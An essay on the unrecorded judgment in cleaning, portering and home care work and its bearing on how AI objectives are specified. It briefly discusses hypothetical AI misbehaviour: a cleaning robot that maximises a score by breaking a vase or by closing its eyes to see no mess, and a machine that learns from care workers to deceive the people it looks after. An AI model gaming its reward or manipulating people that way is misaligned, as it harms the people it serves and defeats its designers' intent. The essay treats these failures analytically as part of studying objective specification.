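# Tacit judgment in routine work and the specification of AI objectives

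## Job descriptions, tacit knowledge and AI objectives

Tacit judgment is a decision that a worker makes well without stating, or being able to state fully, the reasons for it. Nearly all work involves it, including low-status work, which pays badly, earns little respect and is considered unskilled regardless of the skill it takes. Employers describe such jobs in job descriptions, task lists, contracts, checklists and care plans, but these formal task descriptions leave out much of the judgment. Workers supply it themselves, usually without mentioning it. An AI system may be unable to do so, because it learns about the job from whatever records its developers give it. Sociologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have all studied parts of this problem, mostly without reading one another's work.

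### The janitor on paper

The US Department of Labor sponsors O*NET, a public database that describes occupations for job seekers, employers and researchers. O*NET OnLine's *Janitors and Cleaners, Except Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners* covers an occupation of about 2.4 million people, with a median wage of $17.71 an hour in 2025. Its task list includes "Service, clean, or supply restrooms", "Clean building floors by sweeping, mopping, scrubbing, or vacuuming" and a duty to "notify managers" when the building needs major repairs. The list also mentions carpets, chimneys, snow and rodents, but the only people it mentions are managers, not the people who use the restrooms.

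Some survey results further down the same page fit the list badly. Of the respondents, 39% reported constant contact with others and 57% reported face-to-face discussions every day. 51% had "a lot of freedom" to make decisions, and 58% had as much freedom to set their own tasks, priorities and goals. The page lists two essential skills, active listening and speaking. It also has some general headings, such as resolving conflicts, and one line about keeping occupants and visitors safe. But it doesn't describe what janitors use their freedom to decide, or whom they listen to.

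These omissions are understandable, because O*NET's compilers wrote the list to describe an occupation, and human readers supply the rest. Nobody has to tell a new janitor not to vacuum beside someone who is crying on the phone. Some of what the list omits goes beyond good manners, such as the comfort hospital cleaners give patients. A developer who treated the list as the whole job would build a machine that cleans restrooms without taking account of the people in them.

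### Knowing how

Philosophers have terms for part of what the list omits. Gilbert Ryle, in a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), separated knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. A person can know that wet floors are slippery and still not know how to mop a busy corridor without tripping anyone. Ryle argued that skilled action can't always consist of consulting a rule and then carrying it out, because consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. They have to pick the right rule and see how it fits the case. If doing anything well required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule well would require another rule, and nobody would ever get started. People therefore need some competence before they can use any rule.

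Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed the distinction in 2001, arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way they can ride. They added that the rider must grasp this way of riding in a practical manner, which reading a sentence about it does not guarantee. The dispute changes little for job descriptions, because on either view someone can have a correct description of a task and lack the ability to do it.

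Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, supplied the slogan in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". People pick out a familiar face in a crowd and cannot say which features gave it away. His bicycle example, from an earlier book, is more useful here because in that case somebody *can* tell. A cyclist who starts to tip steers into the fall, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean θ, speed v and gravitational acceleration g, the radius r of the curve has to satisfy

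$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g \tan\theta}{v^2}$$

To correct the same lean at half the speed, a cyclist must turn four times as tightly. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it does not keep a beginner upright. A rule can therefore be correct and complete but still useless to the person who has to do the job.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought the word "tacit" covered too many things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into types according to what prevents people from putting it into words.

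- *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could pass on but does not, because it is a secret, or because it seems too obvious to mention, or because the speaker has no idea that the listener lacks it. A colleague never mentions that the supply cupboard opens only if you lift the handle.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge sits in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Here the obstacle is a human one. People cannot steer by Polanyi's formula, but a robot with fast enough sensors could.
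- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in one. How close to stand to a stranger in a lift depends on the country and on how full the lift is, and the answer shifts over time with no one deciding that it should.

Collins held that nobody knew how to give a machine collective tacit knowledge. He wrote this before developers had trained language models on a large share of everything people have written, so his claim now needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

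### Invisible work

Sociologists of work have described the same gap from the organisation's side. They call work invisible when the result depends on it but those in charge do not record, pay for or notice it. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people see work only through indicators, such as physical effort or a finished product, and the indicators change with the setting. A shining floor is good evidence of mopping, but a janitor's decision to wait until a meeting ends before cleaning the room leaves no evidence.

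*A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998), the introduction to a journal issue on invisible work, lists four kinds: work in places nobody sees; work by people others overlook, such as domestic servants; informal dealings that are in no one's job description; and work that managers class as routine although it takes knowledge. Its example of the last is telephone operators. Phone companies scripted their calls second by second, but some callers had problems such as heating that had just gone off and didn't know whom to ask. Michael Muller, who studied operators at the company US West, blamed research methods as well as managers' preconceptions for the view that the work was routine, because analysts had modelled a standard call and such a model doesn't show that anything has been left out.

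Sociologists use the term *articulation work* for a large part of what job descriptions leave out. It means fitting tasks, people and timings together so that the official tasks can happen, especially when something goes wrong. A janitor who finds a meeting running late, cleans the corridor first and warns the next shift about the full bins is doing articulation work. The cleaning depends on these adjustments, which are not themselves cleaning. Computing has long overlooked such work. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) argued from a case in an accounting office that system designers knew how central procedures were to office life but tended to ignore the work of carrying them out.

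A decade later, Suchman and two colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre found a clear example at a large law firm, which they describe in *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994). The firm's lawsuits could involve hundreds of thousands of paper documents, which temporary workers indexed by coding each document's type and parts of its content in a standard format. A senior attorney told the researchers that you would ideally "hire chimpanzees" for this step, and that lawyers would then read the documents properly, "with their brain turned on".

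The researchers watched the coders work. Each coder got a box of several hundred sheets of paper and first had to work out where each document began and ended. Paper clips were an unreliable guide, so the coder had to understand each page well enough to tell whether it belonged with its neighbours. If the parties wrote an agreement on one day, signed it on another and faxed it on a third, the coder had to choose the date that would be most useful to an attorney searching for it later. The index recorded the chosen date but not the reasoning behind it. Meanwhile, the firm's managers were considering closing the unit and sending the coding to the Philippines, with the quality "guaranteed".

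### Three ways to give an AI system an objective

Replacing a worker with an AI system makes the same difficulty more acute, because someone has to supply the system's *objective*, which is what developers train it or tell it to achieve. Goals vary in how fully they can be stated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of keeping an office within two degrees of 20°C, which a thermostat can do. An artist's goal of making something good is vaguer, and some goals are never stated, so observers can only infer them from behaviour. Developers have three main ways to convey a goal.

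Developers can specify an AI system's objective as a score. A formula awards points, for example for each square metre of clean floor, and training adjusts the system to collect as many points as it can.

Developers can also collect demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. Imitation learning trains the system to do what the person did in similar situations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm first works out which goals would explain the person's behaviour, and the system then pursues those goals.

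The remaining way to specify an objective is to describe it in words. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade each output. A *constitution* is a written statement of principles, often with reasons attached, that developers use to train a model's conduct. In practice, developers combine the methods. Marks on a rubric add up to a score, and developers often train a model on examples first and with a score afterwards. They also ask people to pick the better of two outputs and train a second model to turn those choices into a score.

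The best-known example of what an objective can omit involves a cleaning job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example through most of the paper. Suppose the designer rewards the robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase doesn't lower the score, so a robot that maximises the score will knock it over if the straight path is quicker. The formula makes the robot indifferent to the vase, though the designer never intended that. Adding a penalty for broken vases would protect the vase but not the laptop beside it, and Amodei and his colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible kind of damage in advance.

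Their other examples are similar. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can simply close its eyes. A robot tidying an office should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it cannot stop to ask about every object.

O*NET's task list for janitors is slightly better than the imaginary designer's objective, since one entry tells them to follow procedures that prevent damage to "floors and fixtures", but a vase is neither. Employers don't write down that janitors should avoid breaking vases, because applicants already know it. The 2016 robot had only its score to guide it, whereas present-day models are trained on a great deal of text about vases before anyone gives them an objective, so omissions this crude are now the easy cases.

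### Why a judgment goes unrecorded

A judgment may be missing from the record of a job because the people keeping the record didn't notice it, because no one can put it fully into words, or because workers conceal it. Collins's relational knowledge includes both unnoticed and concealed judgments, while his somatic and collective kinds cover those that are hard to put into words. These reasons can overlap in a single case, but they call for different remedies. Ethnography, which means observing the life or work under study for a long time and often taking part in it, can reveal an unnoticed judgment so that someone can write it down. It will not produce a usable written description of a skill such as balance. A worker who hides a practice from a supervisor also has the same motive to hide it from a camera.

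Low status makes it more likely that nobody notices, partly because of distance from the work. The attorney who spoke of chimpanzees did not see the coding being done, and Blomberg and colleagues never came across it during their time with the firm's lawyers. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Making Work Visible*, Suchman argued more generally in a 1995 article that organisational or social distance from work allows people to describe it in stereotypes. Much low-status work is also done at night or out of public view, as Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) observe of cleaners and slaughterhouse workers in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*. *Mechanisms of Invisibility* (2017) says that culture and law hide work, as location does, and argues that hiding it helps keep its price down.

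People who assume a job is mindless do not look for the thinking in it. O*NET places janitors in the same broad band of preparation as electricians and medical assistants, jobs that usually take a year or two of training, which is hard to reconcile with calling the work "unskilled". Engineers also fail to look for the thinking in such work. Nakajima and colleagues reviewed 919 robotics publications that invoke "dull, dirty and dangerous" work, the field's stock reason for building robots, and found that only 8.7% named an actual job and 2.7% defined any of the three words. Low regard for the worker and high confidence in the machine can reinforce each other, which some researchers call an AI failure loop.

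Status has no obvious bearing on whether a judgment will go into words. Surgeons and concert pianists are as stuck as anyone.

Low status probably does affect what workers conceal. Nakajima and colleagues cite an ethnography by Robin Nagle in which New York sanitation crews have "house rules", insider ways of doing the job that conflict with management's regulations. A worker who exercises good judgment by breaking a written rule has reason to keep quiet about it, especially if she is easy to replace. Senior professionals bend rules too, but their job descriptions tend to grant them discretion, so much of what they do on their own judgment is officially allowed. This part of the argument is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Low-status workers also sometimes have reason to make their judgment known. The supervisor of the law firm's coders, whose unit was under threat, wanted the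 attorneys to know how much her staff could do.

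## Field studies of cleaning

Amy Wrzesniewski, Jane Dutton and Gelaye Debebe, who study organisations, interviewed 28 cleaners at one American hospital about their work. All 28 had the same job on paper, but they described it so differently that Wrzesniewski and Dutton (2001), in *Crafting a Job*, divided them into two groups. One group did only the required tasks and dealt with as few people as possible. They disliked cleaning and thought it took little skill. The other group took on extra tasks, talked to patients, showed visitors around and timed their cleaning to fit the work of the ward. They enjoyed the job, considered it highly skilled and thought of themselves as helping patients to heal.

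Wrzesniewski and Dutton use the term *job crafting* for workers changing their tasks, the people they deal with or the way they think about their work. A cleaner who cuts tasks and avoids people is also crafting the job, so job crafting does not always show good judgment. Wrzesniewski and Dutton write that workers may craft a job to find more meaning in it, whatever the effect on others. Only some of what they describe is tacit judgment, such as knowing when a busy ward can do without a corridor for ten minutes.

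They also suggest why cleaners have room to do this. A cleaner's tasks depend little on what co-workers are doing at that moment, and people who work out of their managers' sight see more chances to adjust their jobs. Telephone sales staff, whose managers closely control their tasks and time, see fewer. So the conditions that let cleaners use their judgment also keep managers from noticing it.

Wrzesniewski, Dutton and Debebe (2003), in *Interpersonal sensemaking and the meaning of work*, argued that workers form their idea of a job partly from how other people treat them in it. The study also looked at how cleaners decided whether to approach a patient. According to Fuller and Unwin's (2017) summary in *Job Crafting and Identity in Low-Grade Work*, the cleaners read the boards at the nurses' station and the signs on patients' doors, picked things up from nurses, doctors and administrators,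 imagined the patient's point of view, and remembered their own illnesses and earlier hospital work. They used this knowledge partly to avoid doing harm, since a joke that cheers one patient can upset another. A machine could read the signs on the doors, but the other information would be much harder to collect.

### The room that Luke cleaned twice

Luke was one of the cleaners the team interviewed. He became well known after the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe used him as an example of practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to work out the right thing to do in a particular case. They quote his account at length in *The Janitor and the Judge* (2011).

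A young man had been in a coma in the hospital for about six months after a fight. His father sat with him all day, every day. Luke cleaned the room while the father was out smoking. When the father came back, he met Luke in the hall and shouted at him for not cleaning it. Luke was about to argue, but, he said, "something caught me". He apologised and cleaned the room again, this time "so that he could see me clean it".

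Luke had noticed that the accusation was an honest mistake, because the father had been out of the room. He had heard the son's story, and he took the father's anger to be about the months spent beside a son who did not wake up. Luke also noticed that he was becoming defensive.

He broke no written rule, because his job description had none about relatives. But he did set aside the ordinary rule that people don't accept blame for things they haven't done, and the sensible practice of cleaning only dirty rooms. *A Culture of Caring* (Vance, 2021), a study of hospital housekeepers, cites an estimate that cleaning a patient's room can take 10 to 20 minutes, so the gesture took up working time.

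A supervisor checking a log would have seen that one room was cleaned twice and the rest of the round was running late. If the father had complained, the supervisor would have had a report of a missed room and a cleaner who had apologised for missing it. The second cleaning was valuable because the father watched it, so an inspection of the floor would have found no benefit. A video would help only a little, because it would show a cleaner going back to a clean room because someone shouted, and a machine might learn from it to obey anyone who shouts.

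Schwartz and Sharpe argue that Luke made sense of the father by telling himself a story about him and saw from the story what to do, without weighing up his options or deducing an answer from a general principle about kindness. But Luke explained his reasons quite clearly afterwards, and a hospital could turn them into a rule that cleaners should clean a room again, without arguing, if a distressed relative wrongly says it is dirty. The rule fits Luke's case but works badly when a relative complains every day or a new patient is waiting for another room, and a cleaner has to recognise such cases without having a rule for each. That recognition is the part of Luke's judgment that is hard to put into words, while the rest had only gone unnoticed until an interviewer asked about it.

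Luke may also have apologised to protect himself, since a cleaner who argues with a patient's father risks a complaint. He talked about sympathy and not about fear, but he was describing himself to an interviewer, and the transcript doesn't show which mattered more at the time.

Two of his colleagues told simpler stories. Mike stopped mopping a corridor because a patient recovering from major surgery was walking up and down it for exercise. No one had noticed his decision, but anyone could describe it in a sentence. Charlayne put off vacuuming the visitors' lounge while a family slept there, although her supervisor had told her off about it. She had the same reason to keep quiet about this as the sanitation crews had about their house rules.

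### Porters who were not supposed to talk

Luke's written job description did not mention talking with patients, but managers at a large English hospital discouraged it. Porters there, who move patients, specimens and equipment, were told at their induction that speaking to patients was not part of their role, except to answer direct questions. Fuller and Unwin interviewed 20 of them, a fifth of the permanent porters, as well as 10 managers and supervisors. The porters were on the lowest of the National Health Service's nine pay bands.

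Many porters talked to patients anyway. Jack said he looked at the patient, judged whether they were in the mood to talk, and otherwise used his instinct. Raymond matched his manner to how ill the person was and took corners slowly, because patients lying on a trolley feel the turns. Lee had learned how to talk to patients by working beside porters with 30 or 35 years' experience. This kind of judgment is hard to put into words, and the induction rule also gave porters a reason to keep quiet about it. Kevin said, "there's a lot of things we do which we're not supposed to".

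Cleaners also learn mostly at work. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, 99.3% of American maids and housekeeping cleaners needed on-the-job training in 2024, and 71.3% had no minimum education requirement.

Some of the porters' knowledge was clinical. Malcolm, who had worked at the hospital for more than 30 years, said that he and many of his colleagues took the mains lead along when they moved a patient attached to a syringe pump, because some drugs leave the blood quickly if the pump stops. Other staff often unplugged the pump and left the lead behind. Harry described overruling nurses who thought that a very ill patient could travel without an escort. Both men could explain their reasons, but their knowledge went unnoticed because nobody expected porters to have it.

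Breaking a rule is not always good judgment, however. Kevin said that porters took patients' confidential notes from the trolley when the ward staff were busy, and that they dealt with a patient's oxygen if a nurse was present, though they weren't supposed to do either. A hospital has good reasons for both rules. Anyone who copied everything experienced porters do would copy these habits along with Malcolm's.

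Other porters kept to the written job because they saw no sense in doing more for the pay. Dennis would not deal with a violent patient, because the security guards earned much more than he did and could do it themselves. Fuller and Unwin regard sticking to the written job as the less risky choice, since porters who did more earned nothing extra and were breaking the hospital's rules.

### Infection, waste and "light" work

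The US task list for hospital cleaners is O*NET OnLine's *Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners*, which also covers cleaners in hotels and private homes. It includes emptying wastebaskets and an instruction to "transport other trash and waste to disposal areas". In a hospital, that waste can include infectious waste, solvents, expired medicines, toxic cancer drugs and radioactive material, as well as ordinary rubbish, according to Sine and Duplechan's *Roles of Environmental Services Workers' Wages and Status in Patient Safety* (2022). Hospitals have to handle each type according to its own regulations. Much of the knowledge this requires is written down in regulations and training material, though not in the task list, and a cleaner still has to recognise what is in the bag.

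Drawing on their experience in hospital administration, Sine and Duplechan also write that hospitals often blame cleaners when an inspector finds a mistake. A cleaner who expects blame has a reason to deal with a misplaced needle quietly instead of reporting it. The hospital then doesn't learn that somebody is putting needles in the wrong bin.

In *Hospital Trash* (1998), Karen Messing, a Canadian researcher on women's work, let hospital cleaners describe their part in preventing disease. Vance reports that these cleaners thought they played an important part in patients' care, especially for patients without regular visitors. The eight housekeepers Vance interviewed at an American academic hospital described themselves as a bridge between patients and clinical staff. One made a point of never asking patients what was wrong with them, a judgment about privacy that is easy to state in a sentence.

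Hacker, Debono and colleagues (2022), in *Falling through the cracks*, reviewed the literature on cleaners and patient safety and found that it generally presents cleaners as doing repetitive work apart from patients. Hospitals exclude cleaners from the healthcare team, its decisions and communication between professions. This matters because a cleaner who comes in every day may notice that a talkative patient has gone quiet. Hacker and colleagues say that cleaners ease patients' isolation and alert clinical staff to changes in patients. Their short commentary argues for involving cleaners in safety, but doesn't count how many warnings they give or how often anyone acts on them. When such observations go unnoticed, it is often because the cleaner has nobody to tell, and contracting out the cleaning puts another company between the cleaner and the hospital.

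Effort can be as hard to see as knowledge. Hospitals in Quebec used to assign women to dusting, cleaning toilets and emptying bins, and men to mopping, polishing and vacuuming. When the law banned sex discrimination in hiring, they renamed the jobs "light" and "heavy" work but kept the tasks the same. The heavy jobs paid more, and men still did almost all of them. For *'Light' and 'heavy' work in the housekeeping service of a hospital*, Messing, Courville and Chatigny (1998) watched cleaners on the wards and in the offices of an acute-care hospital and assessed their workload with several indicators. They point out that employers organise work partly around what managers and workers believe about the people who do it.

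The official American description of housekeeping still begins with "light cleaning duties". In the survey on the same page, 70% of respondents said that they bend or twist their bodies continually or almost continually, and 82% said that they make repetitive motions that often. The work can also get heavier while the description stays the same, since "make beds" covers a bed with two pillows or six. In *Cleaning Up After Globalization*, Messing and Seifert (2006) found that cleaners in two Montreal hotels had more operations to complete, and more and heavier items to clean, than before.

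### Other people's hotel rooms

Maria Thulemark, a cultural geographer at Dalarna University in Sweden, and two colleagues studied hotel cleaning by doing it. *The invisible hotel cleaner* (2025), an article from the Swedish research funder Forte, describes how they worked at five hotels for one to two weeks at a time. Guests did not greet them, and some changed clothes in front of them. The researchers found themselves avoiding guests so as not to disturb them. A hotel cleaner has to leave obvious signs that someone has cleaned while staying out of sight herself, which takes many small decisions about when to knock, look away or come back later. Most of these decisions go unnoticed, especially when she makes them well.

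Thulemark also kept out of sight to avoid being given more work. Lunch was the only official break, so she learned to rest by lingering in a room. Cleaners understandably keep this sort of judgment quiet. It doesn't directly help the guest, but cleaners need it to last a whole shift.

At one of the hotels, a male guest made a habit of being naked when the cleaners came in. The women did not want to enter his room, so they asked a male colleague to clean it and did not tell their manager. This protected the women and got the room cleaned, but it also hid the problem from the manager, who had no reason to confront the guest. The hotel's records would have shown an ordinary clean room, so a system trained on them could not have learned about the problem.

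Cleaners in an occupied room also decide what is rubbish. The official list requires them to protect guests' property and report found articles to supervisors, but it doesn't help them decide whether a receipt with a phone number on the back, lying next to the bin, is property. If a hotel tells its cleaners to throw away only what is in the bin, empty pizza boxes stay on the floor. People usually get this right by imagining what the guest would miss, though they would struggle to explain exactly how.

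The clearest example of a bodily skill came from the laundry room. Cleaners told the researchers about a colleague in his twenties who folded bathrobes almost magically well, and one researcher later watched him do it. He had learned the skill by sewing clothes as a child labourer, before he came to Sweden as an unaccompanied refugee. A personnel form would not have listed that work as a qualification, and the skill, like balancing on a bicycle, is hard to put into words.

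### How far to trust these accounts

Most of this evidence is workers' descriptions of themselves. The samples are small, and the interviewers did not ask patients whether what the workers did helped them. Denzil, one of the English porters, liked to ask patients "who wants a free op today then?" He said that most of them had a laugh and forgot about the operation. That may be true of those who laughed, but the joke may not have helped the others.

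Several of the researchers were also looking for meaning in the work. Vance, a nurse, had admired hospital housekeepers for 17 years before she interviewed any, though she kept a reflective journal and checked her findings with the participants to limit the effect of this admiration. Fuller and Unwin analysed their transcripts with categories taken from the American study of cleaners, which made them more likely to find the same kinds of caring. Schwartz and Sharpe were writing a book about practical wisdom and chose stories that suited it.

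Some of the evidence is harder to dismiss. Kevin admitted to breaking rules, which was unlikely to impress an interviewer whose research the hospital was paying for. Thulemark and her colleagues did the cleaning themselves. Both of the larger interview studies found workers who did little beyond the written job, so the interviewers were not only hearing what they hoped to hear. The evidence gives good reason to believe that cleaners and porters make these judgments, but it doesn't establish how many of them do or how much patients benefit.

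The cleaners who did the minimum also pose a practical problem for anyone who wants to train a machine on cleaners' work. A developer who recorded all 28 American cleaners would have recorded both groups and needed some way to decide which to copy. Asking the cleaners whether their job mattered might not have separated the two groups. In a later paper by the same team, which Vance cites, all 29 cleaners interviewed considered their job critical to running the hospital.

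### The acts and the official list

In most of these cases, a worker did an official task at a different time, did it in front of somebody, or skipped it. The table compares some of these cases with the nearest entry on O*NET's list for housekeeping cleaners or, for the porters, on the National Health Service's list of duties.

| What the worker did | Nearest official task | Why the judgment went unrecorded |
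|---|---|---|
| Cleaned a clean room while a patient's father watched | Clean rooms | Unnoticed; partly hard to put into words |
| Stopped mopping so that a patient could walk | Sweep, scrub, wax or polish floors | Unnoticed |
| Let a family sleep instead of vacuuming | Clean rugs and carpets | Kept quiet |
| Judged whether a patient wanted to talk | Move patients | Hard to put into words; kept quiet |
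| Took the pump's mains lead along | Move patients | Unnoticed |
| Gave a naked guest's room to a male colleague | Clean rooms | Kept quiet |
| Folded bathrobes quickly and perfectly | Iron and fold dried items | Hard to put into words |

Luke's job description had 20 entries. Schwartz and Sharpe write that none of them mentions another human being, which is true except for "Clean patient bedside equipment", where patients appear only as the people the equipment is for. O*NET's list of tasks for housekeeping cleaners, which also has 20 entries, doesn't mention patients and mentions guests only in connection with their rooms and property.

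As with janitors, the survey ratings further down the page don't fit the list well. "Assisting and Caring for Others", which the site defines as including emotional support for patients, ranks second in importance among work activities, behind general physical activity. Of the respondents, 45% dealt with unpleasant or angry people at least once a week. A lot of freedom to make decisions without supervision was reported by 29%, while 24% reported none. The ratings combine hospitals with hotels and private homes, so they don't show whether hospital cleaners have more or less of this freedom than other cleaners.

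## Field studies of paid care

Care aides help people with everyday tasks such as washing, eating and getting to the toilet. Home care workers do this in the client's house, sometimes for years, and nursing aides do it in institutions. For *Making Care Work*, Buch (2010) followed workers and older people at two Chicago home care agencies, which she calls Belltower and Plusmore. Belltower's clients paid for their own care, while the state of Illinois paid for Plusmore's clients, who had little money.

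### Scoring a person's needs

Before Plusmore could send anyone, a case manager visited the applicant and filled in a form covering fifteen activities, such as bathing, preparing meals and managing money. The case manager scored each activity from 0 to 3 twice, once for how impaired the person was and once for how much help they still lacked. A poor result on a short test of memory and reasoning added 10 points, for a maximum of 100. In 2008 a person with fewer than 29 points got nothing. A score of 32 qualified a person for up to $341 of care a month, or about five hours a week, while 33 qualified them for up to $629, or more than nine hours. The case manager then usually faxed Plusmore a care plan listing the monthly hours and the activities the client needed help with.

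Buch sees some sense in this. Partly because the form leaves out nearly everything about the person, it limits how far a case manager can favour people she likes. Illinois had a fixed budget to divide among strangers and needed some way to compare them.

Belltower had to win customers, so its supervisors asked clients more questions. One visited a woman who had lost a lot of weight after heart surgery and asked what she liked to eat. When the woman shrugged, the supervisor suggested pot roast, meatloaf and mashed potatoes until she grinned. Belltower's supervisors also thought about which worker would get on with which client. Plusmore's supervisors had about 350 clients each and mostly matched workers to clients by timetable and address, so clients had to go through several workers to find one who suited them.

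### Ms. Murphy's milk

Maureen Murphy, a Belltower client, grew up as a foster child on a small farm in County Cork, and a meal without a glass of milk felt incomplete to her. She had lost much of her sense of smell, and pasteurised milk can go bad without looking any different, so milk had become one of the riskier things in her refrigerator. Her doctor suggested a fortified drink that keeps for months.

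Sally Middleton, a home care worker, let the woman she cared for keep drinking milk and made it safer. Middleton bought the smallest carton the nearby drugstore sold. Whenever she put away new groceries, she smelled the milk already there and threw out any that had spoiled.

In January 2007 Sally missed one Tuesday shift. That Thursday Ms. Murphy felt shaky, realised at nearly two in the afternoon that she hadn't eaten, and drank a glass of milk. About an hour later she had stomach cramps, then trouble breathing, then began to vomit. Sally asked what Ms. Murphy had eaten and checked the milk carton, which was nearly empty and smelled strongly. She sat with Ms. Murphy for almost two hours, tried to reach the doctor, and rode with her in the ambulance without knowing whether Belltower would pay for the extra time. Ms. Murphy spent nearly a week in hospital. The milk was the most likely cause,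 and Sally blamed herself, though nobody else did.

A care plan like the ones Plusmore received would have listed all this as "preparing meals", with a number of hours. A log of Sally's visits would have shown that she shopped and cooked. On most days the smelling made no difference, because the milk was fine. Buch had watched Sally do it and thought little of it until the week it failed. A camera would have recorded it too, but a system learning from the footage would have had to identify one sniff as important among hundreds of visits in which it changed nothing.

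Once somebody has noticed the habit, it is easy to write down in one line, but Sally's decision to keep the milk is harder to turn into an instruction. She had judged that milk mattered enough to this woman to justify some risk, and that she could keep the risk small by visiting regularly. "Let clients keep risky foods they love" would be a bad rule for a client who forgets what she has already eaten.

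### Borrowed senses

Buch calls this *phenomenological empathy*, meaning that workers use their own senses to estimate what a client's body will feel. Eileen Silverman, another Belltower client, liked her baths nearly scalding. Her worker, Maria Arellano, tested the water first, but she couldn't sit in it for half an hour to feel how the heat built up. She went by what had been all right before, knew that the safe temperature changed with Mrs. Silverman's health and the weather, and kept coming back to check. A thermometer would measure the water better than Maria did, but she would still have to judge how hot was too hot for Mrs. Silverman that morning.

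Maria made dozens of such adjustments on an ordinary shopping trip. Mrs. Silverman resisted using her cane, so at the supermarket Maria asked her to push the cart, which gave her something to lean on without anyone noticing. At McDonald's Maria put ice in Mrs. Silverman's tea and tested it with a finger before saying it was ready. Buch, who came along and tried to help, kept getting things wrong. Mrs. Silverman asked Buch the difference between "natural" and "original" applesauce, and Buch said the natural kind probably had no added sugar. Mrs. Silverman immediately chose the other one. Maria, exasperated, said she would never have mentioned the sugar.

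Kim Little, who worked for Plusmore, cooked beans for a retired waiter called Mr. Samson. She tried not to ask him how he wanted things, because questions irritated him, and she worked out the salt and spices from other dishes he had liked. She cut his food into small pieces and kept each kind separate on the plate. Mr. Samson, whose mother had been a superb cook, described the results as "edible". A developer who trained a machine using client satisfaction as the score would have had trouble telling Kim's careful cooking from careless cooking.

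Workers had to set aside their own tastes. Some clients wouldn't even let them reheat food from home, because of the smell. One worker, Grace, cooked Thanksgiving dinner for her family and took plates of it to her client, Mrs. Jefferson, who had said she loved ham and macaroni cheese. Nearly a week later the plates were still in the refrigerator, almost untouched. *Senses of care*, a later article by Buch, reports that some workers came to feel that their clients' needs and preferences took priority over their own comfort. Mrs. Jefferson hoarded things, and her house smelled strongly. Grace found it filthy but put up with it because she thought too much change would upset Mrs. Jefferson. Someone who inferred Grace's preferences from her behaviour might conclude that she didn't mind the mess.

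Some of what these workers did was ethically questionable. Grace's supervisor wanted Mrs. Jefferson to eat something more substantial than sweetened cereal. Grace knew that Mrs. Jefferson wouldn't eat breakfast at all without several spoonfuls of sugar on it, so she secretly refilled the sugar bowl with an artificial sweetener. Buch presents this as skilled care, and it probably did get Mrs. Jefferson to eat, but it also deceived her about the food in her own kitchen. Maria's silence about the applesauce is similar but milder. A machine that learned from Grace and Maria could learn to manage people by controlling what they know. Most clients would object to this, but nothing in the demonstrations indicates that they would.

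### Milk, bread and guilt

In 1997 Congress cut the home care budget of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Deborah Stone, who writes on health policy, later interviewed home care workers in New England, whose agencies banned much of what clients wanted. In The American Prospect she describes aides who were not allowed to rub prescription cream on a client's back or lift a client who had fallen, although any neighbour could do both. One aide said that if a client only wanted to sit and talk, she would try to coax them into a shampoo or other hands-on care, because otherwise the agency wouldn't get paid.

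On her way home, another aide bought milk and bread for a man who lived three miles from the shop. This broke the agency's rules, and she used the word "guilty" three times when she told Stone about it. Nearly all the care staff Stone spoke to had visited clients on their days off. They also treated problems that weren't the official reason for the visit, and sometimes looked after the client's husband or wife. They knew what not to write down, and their nurse supervisors deliberately ignored what they were doing.

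According to Stone, the aides had to obey two sets of rules, the agency's and those of ordinary decency, and could not always keep both. They defended themselves by saying they were human beings, friends or citizens, and none claimed special expertise. Their judgment in these cases was largely a refusal to stop acting as a decent neighbour would, and they hid it for the same reason the English hospital porters hid their conversations with patients.

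In Chicago, workers and clients did each other hidden favours. A worker called Loretta climbed a ladder to hang curtains and stood on a chair every month to scrub grease off the kitchen walls, both against Plusmore's rules. Clients gave workers clothes, or signed time sheets for hours the workers hadn't worked, sometimes as a birthday present or because they knew the worker had no paid leave. *Troubling gifts of care* (2014), another of Buch's articles, argues that such gifts are crucial to building good care relationships. But when a client and a worker fell out, the client could report an earlier present as a theft, and Plusmore fired workers for false time sheets. A false time sheet looks the same whether the client was generous or the worker was dishonest, and electronically timed visits would catch both.

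### Kindness on a schedule

Nursing homes have many rules. The anthropologist Nancy Foner did intensive fieldwork in a nursing home in New York. *The hidden injuries of bureaucracy* (1995), her article on the home's rules, argues that they are essential for running the place and reducing neglect and abuse, but that they also get in the way of compassionate care. *The Caregiving Dilemma*, also by Foner, describes aides at the bottom of the nursing hierarchy who had to be kind to frail residents while satisfying supervisors, relatives and regulations.

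Much of the conflict comes from a shortage of time. In *Caring*, jomo, an American nursing aide, describes looking after eight residents in an eight-hour shift, with two hours spent on meals. That left 45 minutes for each resident, including a trip to the toilet at least every two hours, and jomo also had to fit in one shower per shift. When managers proposed assigning one aide in four only to showers, the other aides calculated that they would have 25 to 30 minutes for each resident. On such a schedule, an aide who lets a resident dress herself slowly has less time to help another use the toilet.

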